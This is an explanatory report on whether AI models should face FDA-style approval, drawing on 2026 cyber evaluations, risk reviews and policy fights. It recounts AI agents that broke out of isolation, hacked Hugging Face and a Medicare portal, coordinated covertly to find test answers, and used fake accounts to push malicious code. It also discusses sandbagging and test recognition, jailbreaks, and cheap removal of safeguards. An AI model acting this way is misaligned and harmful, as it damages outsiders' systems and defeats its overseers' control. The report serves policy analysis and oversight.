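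UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It too relies on developers for early access. It has run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model with older ones on equal terms, an advantage that the law firm Stephenson Harwood highlights. Unlike CAISI, it still publishes results in some detail.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

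On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. The company withheld a general release and gave the model to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their software. UK AISI had early access and described its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The testers began with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the two hardest of the four difficulty levels, they averaged the results of five runs and let the model use up to 50 million tokens in each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a cap on them works much like a time limit. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

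Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack involves many steps. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to go from exploring the network to fully controlling it, which the testers estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

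Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way, so the testers did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems.

The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, once someone had given it access. They could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Its performance was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably do better than the testers did.

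Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do something, but they measure its success rate poorly. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally capable versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

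### How this differs from a Phase 3 trial

The institute's main test has some features of the large trials that a drug must pass before approval:

| | Phase 3 drug trial | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 300 to 3,000 patients | 10 attempts by one model |
| Comparison | Similar patients who get a placebo or another treatment | Other models on the same network |
| Outcome | Fixed in advance, such as kidney failure | Number of steps completed, out of 32 |
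| Result | Difference between the groups | 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model |
| Pass mark | Usually a significance level of 0.025 | None published |

The test has a clear outcome, and comparing the new model with older ones shows how much more it can do. But drug reviewers would call taking over a simulated network a surrogate endpoint. It plausibly predicts real attacks, as protein in the urine predicts kidney failure, but nobody has measured how well.

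The test also doesn't measure how much a criminal would gain from the model. That requires an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model and compare the two groups. This is much closer to a Phase 3 trial. Anthropic has run uplift trials in biology, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions "concerning results" from them in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Uplift trials also can only measure a surrogate, because no one can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen.

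The lack of a pass mark matters most for approval. A drug company and the FDA know roughly what result would count as success before a trial starts. UK AISI did not say how many completed attacks would make a model too dangerous to release, and it didn't have to, because it can't block a release. A regulator would need to choose that number before seeing the results. Otherwise, the company would argue that three in ten was acceptable, and the regulator would have no earlier standard to cite.

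### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a nerve agent 3,000 times and it refuses every time. The model could still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, statisticians consider a value of p implausible if it would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three". For 3,000 tries, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

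If people use the model a billion times in situations like those in the test, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures. The actual number could be far lower, but the test can't rule out a million. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in a billion, the testers would need three billion tries without a failure.

Drug trials have the same limit. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 trial patients could still affect as many as 2,000 of the two million people who later take the drug. The FDA accepts this risk because the trial has also measured a benefit and the agency keeps monitoring the drug after approval. Most drug injuries also happen to one patient at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern and the agency can act before everyone has taken the drug.

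A computer could easily run a million tries on a model, and a million without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in a million. But this calculation assumes that the tries resemble future use and are independent of one another, and both assumptions are much less likely to hold for a model than for a drug.

Random tests won't resemble future use if an attacker chooses the prompts. Even if testers would hit on a dangerous prompt only once in ten million random tries, an attacker who finds it on purpose can use it every time. In June 2026, a company other than Anthropic found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already in use.

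Copies of a model also fail together because they all have the same parameters. A drug may harm a patient with a rare gene and be harmless to everyone else, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the rest, and the person who finds it can post it online the same afternoon. Because repeated tests also run on the same parameters, 3,000 rewordings of one question can be closer to a single try than to 3,000 independent ones.

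Even counting the tries can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three cases. A fourth was in transcripts the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, about 2,500 times higher. The second rate is more useful for judging the danger, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

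A safeguard can also pass every test and still not be running where people use the model. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms, had access. The article does not report that anyone built a weapon. Testing the filters before release would not have uncovered the gap. The FDA's closest equivalent to checking for such a gap is a factory inspection, which is separate from its review of trial results.

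### Models that recognize a test

A drug works the same way in a trial as it does at home, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test recognition.

Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls, which it left partly off on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If its training rewards caution in many artificial dilemmas, it may learn to be cautious in situations that look artificial.

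A model that recognizes it is being tested can mislead testers in two ways. It may behave better than it would in use, which makes its safeguards and character look stronger than they are. It may also do worse than it could on a dangerous task, known as sandbagging, which makes it look less capable than it is.

The best-known dispute about this followed a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about why. The newer models may have learned better conduct, or they may have been more aware of being tested. The test scores fit both explanations, but only the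 first gives much reason to expect good behavior after release.

A false belief about being in a test can also do harm. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the test's designers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it was attacking real computers.

Testers can make their scenarios look more like ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or study how the model behaves in real use inside the company. Studying real use is probably the most informative, but it requires the company's internal records, which the public descriptions of CAISI's agreements don't mention. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior,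 but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When the tests can't settle the question, a company has to argue from several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic does in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rates the risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February. Among the limitations, it lists that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than it believes.

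In October, METR, the nonprofit that now has staff working inside Anthropic, reviewed the section of the company's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models as of July low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well.

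The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR has since received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, also gets the underlying data and can have inspectors check that data.

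METR had much more access for its next reviews, in November, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

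Similarly, METR (2026) agreed in May with Anthropic's earlier conclusion about automated research, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, citing its small staff, its social ties to AI company employees and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the compromises that voluntary access requires: METR contested few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. The October review was critical enough to embarrass Anthropic, so METR does not automatically endorse the company's claims. But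 readers still have to rely on the few people who have seen the evidence to judge whether the risk is low.

### Who has to prove what

A review before release is useful even though testing can't prove a model safe, because testing can prove that a model is dangerous, and that takes much less evidence. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which was enough to establish that it could. If it had failed all ten times, the testers could have concluded only that its success rate was probably below 26 percent.

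This difference makes it important who bears the burden of proof. If the government must prove danger before it can stop a release, models will go on sale with any dangers its testers miss. An office with $15 million would have to find the problem, often within weeks, in a model that its developer has studied for months. The developer would also have little reason to look hard for dangers that the government might miss.

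The opposite rule, that the developer must prove its model safe, can't work if "safe" means no chance of catastrophe. By the rule of three, no practical number of tests would meet that standard. Sexton describes calling a model safe as "an assessment, not a scientific fact". A regulator applying the rule would have to refuse every model or pretend that the ones it approved had met the standard.

The FDA avoids this problem by making the sponsor prove a specific claim. A developer could likewise have to show that its model, with safeguards removed and a stated token budget, completes no more simulated attacks in a test set than models already on the market do. If it completes more, the developer would have to show that the released version's safeguards hold up against skilled people trying to break them for a stated number of hours. Government testers would try to disprove the developer's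 claims using attacks the developer had not seen. A model that passed would still pose some risk, and the law would have to specify how much is acceptable and who decides.

At present, the developer usually decides whether a model is safe to release. Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* in April 2026 that OpenAI's new model might be totally safe to release or might not be, and that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals should make that decision. A regulator would face the same uncertainty but would not earn money from the release.

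An approval that rests mainly on what a model can't yet do should also expire quickly. METR called the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which is the part of the case most likely to change. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but within about a month a newer version sold under the same name completed it.

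## Harm before release, and models that cannot be recalled

Before a company releases a model, its staff run it for weeks or months, sometimes with the safeguards off. In three incidents in June and July 2026, AI models attacked outsiders' computer systems while being run by researchers or testers, not customers. Requiring approval before release also does little about models that anyone can already download, and American companies now use many such models from China.

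### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

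The direct harm was small. The portal held statistics, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The slow notification was more serious. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

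A release review could not have prevented the breach, because the agent was internal and not awaiting release. If OpenAI had submitted a public version, the reviewers would have seen it with safeguards that the internal agent lacked.

### Hugging Face and the kill switch bill

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this model was already in public use.

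OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they gained access, shared their methods with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taking a limited amount of private data. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

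OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, the company opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials around July 10.

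Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI had received an alert well before OpenAI noticed. The authorities therefore seem to have heard about the attack before its source was known.

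On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

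Such an order would have come too late here. Until July 20 even OpenAI did not know its models were responsible, so the secretary would not have known which company to order. The power would have been more useful on June 27 or July 5, but only if OpenAI had been required to report what it was seeing.

A release gate would have missed the research model. It might have caught GPT-5.6 Sol, but reviewers could have found out how dangerous that model was only by running much the same test that went wrong.

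### When the government runs the test

The UK AISI incident shows that this problem also arises outside companies. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

A government body was running this test, so the authorities did not have to wait for a company's email. The institute was deliberately running Mythos 5 without its normal protections, so it matters little whether Anthropic had already released the model to customers. A release review would not have prevented the attack, because such a review consists of tests like this one.

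Requiring approval for every frontier model would lead to more of these tests, which create some of the risk that the review is supposed to reduce. Drug trials have the same problem, and the FDA deals with it by regulating trials as well as sales.

### Permission before the first test

The FDA's authority begins before the first human dose. A sponsor can work with chemicals in a laboratory without the agency's permission, but needs it once the drug could hurt a person.

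The closest equivalent to the first human dose is the first time an AI model can affect computers outside its developer's control. A rule that applied whenever a developer planned to give a model internet access would have covered the Medicare agent and Mythos 5. It would have missed the Hugging Face case, because the developer believed it had isolated the models. A permit would therefore also have to cover isolated tests of models that might be able to break out.

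A developer could file one application for a whole program of tests, as a drug sponsor can for several trials. The application would describe the model's expected abilities, the computers it would run on, the safeguards that would be turned off, and the staff who would watch it and could stop it. Testing could begin after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. Early tests would be small and closely watched, like a Phase 1 trial, and later tests could use more copies of the model and run longer.

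Inspection would catch some simple mistakes. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, described earlier, happened after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, according to Freedman and Hadfield. Nobody noticed at the time. An inspector who checked the connections beforehand might have found the error quickly.

A reviewer would have had more trouble spotting the problem in OpenAI's plan, because the models escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. The isolation probably looked adequate on paper. But a permit could also have required the company to stop and report any unauthorized internet access. A two-week hold imposed on July 5 would have paused the tests through the time when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a rule depends on the right people understanding the warning, and OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not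 know how the agents had been communicating.

Outsiders could help decide when to stop, like the independent committees that monitor the results of large drug trials. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether to interrupt their own company's work. A committee might also have questioned the test, because a model told to keep trying at a task it can't solve has more reason to look for another way to get the answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

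A permit required only for testing would come too late, because the agents in the Hugging Face case had first learned to communicate during training in May. Under a training permit like the one in *Certified Safe*, the reviewer would need to know whether the model could run programs, reach other computers or exchange messages with copies of itself, as well as how much computing the training would use. A long run that only trains a model to predict text could need less supervision than a shorter one that rewards an agent for breaking into software.

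Internal deployment is harder to regulate because it covers everything from fixing a spreadsheet to designing the next model. Requiring permission for every use would be impractical, but a permit could limit the accounts and tools an internal model may use, and the company would apply again only when it wanted to exceed those limits. A rule against giving an agent open internet access without its usual safeguards might have stopped the Medicare agent, while a rule about dangerous subjects would not have, because the agent's task was harmless.

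These permits would have drawbacks. A 30-day wait, like the one for drug trials, would be long for a company that tests new versions of a model every week, and it would delay the tests that reveal danger. The regulator would also learn details of unreleased models that rivals and foreign spies would like to have. For routine work, it may be better to license the testing facility than each test, as the United States does for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Those laboratories must register, accept inspections and report any escape.

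Fast reporting would be less burdensome and might do nearly as much good. A drug sponsor has seven days to report a suspected reaction that is unexpected and life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious unexpected ones. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. In another case, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents exchanged tips on a little-used German programming wiki for about two months, and the public learned of it from independent researchers. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

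Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes proposed standards for every frontier company that wants to operate there, including security controls at all stages of development and rapid notice of incidents. The government's AI Safety Institute would check models independently, and companies that refused could face penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Officials have also recommended a criminal offense for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. These plans would apply earlier than a release gate would, but so far they mostly punish companies for breaking the rules rather than require a permit before training starts.

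### A product that nobody can take back

The FDA could collect Merrell's thalidomide pills because it had a list of the doctors who held them. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model. Each person who downloads it can make more copies, and those copies still work after the original is deleted.

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Such a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without anyone disclosing where it came from, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The chairs compare it to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to help replace. But network equipment is easier to find than a renamed model inside another product.

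The investigation looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The third company, Anysphere, built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that this became public only after an independent developer recognized the Moonshot model.

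Drug approval works by controlling sales, and Airbnb and DoorDash bought nothing from the Chinese developers. How much of this a US gate would cover depends on what the law counts as a release:

| How a Chinese model reaches Americans | Would a US release gate apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access over the internet | Yes, though enforcement might mean blocking a foreign service |
| An American cloud company offers it to customers | Only if hosting a model counts as releasing it |
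| A company downloads it for its own use, as Airbnb did | Only if the law also covers users |
| A company builds a product on it, as Anysphere did | Only if the modified version needs its own approval |
| A criminal abroad uses it to attack an American company | No |

Safeguards on open-weight models are also weak. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House findings, researchers cut the refusal rate of a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. A reviewer should therefore judge an open-weight model roughly as if it had no safeguards. Its developer could still try to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, but could not rely on filters that users can remove.

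An American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee said the Zhipu model could write complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu and may have an interest in saying so, but the US government's standards institute also called the model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks.

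If an American regulator allowed any model that added no danger beyond what was already available, one foreign release would lower the safety standard for everyone. An American company could point to the Zhipu model and argue, often correctly, that refusing a similar one would protect nobody.

### Starting with the largest developers

An approval requirement with these gaps could still be worth having if it applied to the few largest developers first. Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had five months to repair their software before an open-weight model matched it at cyberattacks. A regulator that refused to approve such a model would gain similar time for repairs. But the refusal may only delay attackers from getting an equally powerful model, whereas a refused drug can stay off the market for good.

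The value of that delay depends on how far the reviewed companies are ahead of open-weight models. With a five-month lead, a ten-week review could finish while the model was still well ahead of anything people could download. With a one-month lead, an equally capable open-weight model would be out before the review ended. The chairs warn that people can no longer assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

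Holding back an American model might also slow foreign ones. The chairs found that much of China's apparent progress came from training on the answers of American models, which foreign developers can't do with a model they can't access. They have other ways to improve, though, so holding a model back would slow them less if the chairs have overstated how much of the progress depends on copying.

But developers not subject to approval would gain customers from those that are, and Chinese models are already cheap and good enough for many uses. By the committees' count, they accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. Strict approval requirements for American open-weight models could therefore push more companies toward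 Chinese ones that no American official had reviewed. The chairs want the government to support more American open-weight models instead, but nobody could recall those after release either.

### Customers, cloud services and chips

The government can also put pressure on the people who use a model. The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want companies to record which models their products contain (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Large companies would probably comply, because they have contracts to lose and auditors to satisfy, but they would need time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, although it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

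Criminals would ignore such rules. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks this autumn using a DeepSeek model and a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security. Banning American companies from using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks.

Cloud companies could do more of the enforcement, since many businesses run their models on rented computers. The law could forbid cloud providers to host large models that have not passed review. A provider can check the models in its own catalog fairly easily, but checking what customers run on rented machines is much harder, because customers can rename or modify a model and have good reasons to keep their data private. An attacker could also use a provider in another country.

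Controls on advanced chips could slow the training of the next powerful model abroad, and might give the United States leverage to persuade other countries to adopt similar reviews. But they do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Stripping the safeguards from the Zhipu model took a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, far too little for a regulator watching large data centers to notice.

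## The White House in 2026: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

No federal law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model that was already on sale, and persuaded OpenAI to withhold another from most of its customers. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that described government testing as voluntary.

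### From Hassett's remark to a canceled signing

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order on AI models that could create security weaknesses. He said such models should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He was referring to models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release a month earlier.

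Not all of his colleagues agreed. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, played down the remark inside the administration. David Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired an advisory council. He said on television that the real issue was Chinese and other foreign models, which would have advanced cyber abilities within six months. He thought the government should strengthen American computer systems, not constrain American companies.

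Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. A leaked draft of the order had the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate models in secret, while civilian offices helped define which models qualified. Görgen considers this the biggest departure from the FDA model. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and can be sued over its decisions, whereas intelligence agencies work in secret by default. Few civilian offices can match the NSA's expertise in cyberattacks, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws.

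President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and the White House had invited executives from the leading AI companies. He called off the ceremony that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Görgen cites, Sacks had spoken to him in the preceding hours, as had Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop frontier models.

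The draft would have blocked very little, because participation was voluntary and one clause disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Its most demanding provision was government access to the most capable models up to 90 days before release. Even so, Sacks told a senior official he worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main reported change was to the period of early access, which is now up to 30 days. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this as much shorter than the draft's 90 days. If the phone calls changed the text, they probably led to this shorter period.

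### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The third section of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyberattack ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models".

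The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Those partners could use it to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, so a cautious government could ask for a much longer wait without departing from the text.

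The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone plan the release of a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the government's testers find something alarming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. The report also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

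Opponents of an FDA for AI could take some comfort from section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from basing a licensing system on that section of the order, but it doesn't ban licensing. Section 5(a) makes explicit that any power they have under another law is unaffected. The Commerce Department already had such a power, because it controls exports.

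Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials held its model for 60 days instead of 30.

The rest of the order concerns defense. The Treasury Department, for example, was to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Such measures address the same danger as a release gate, and they can also help against foreign models that an American gate would not cover.

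### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strict safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defending their software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

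UK AISI's results were less reassuring than that summary. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, as reporting "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. His team could get harmful answers to single questions within a few hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered foreign residents of the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans who were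 still legally allowed to use Fable 5.

The government has not published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the order. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department sends such letters fairly often to stop American chips from reaching particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in weapons programs. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had not previously needed an export license, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

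The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

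Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, the Amazon report showed that a filter had let through a request it should have blocked, but not that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

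Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The British jailbreak looks like a better reason for caution than the Amazon report, but there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision.

Access returned in stages after private negotiations. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. Writing to the company, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and its commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

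By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded access to new models and their safeguards before release, lend technical staff to the testers, provide computing for joint research, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of this continued existing work, but together the promises went well beyond the 30 days of access in the executive order. Anthropic made them publicly on the day the controls ended, which makes it hard to think of them as entirely voluntary.

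Eighteen days is only about 6 percent of a 10-month commercial life, but Anthropic lost them right after the launch, when a new model faces the least competition.

### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

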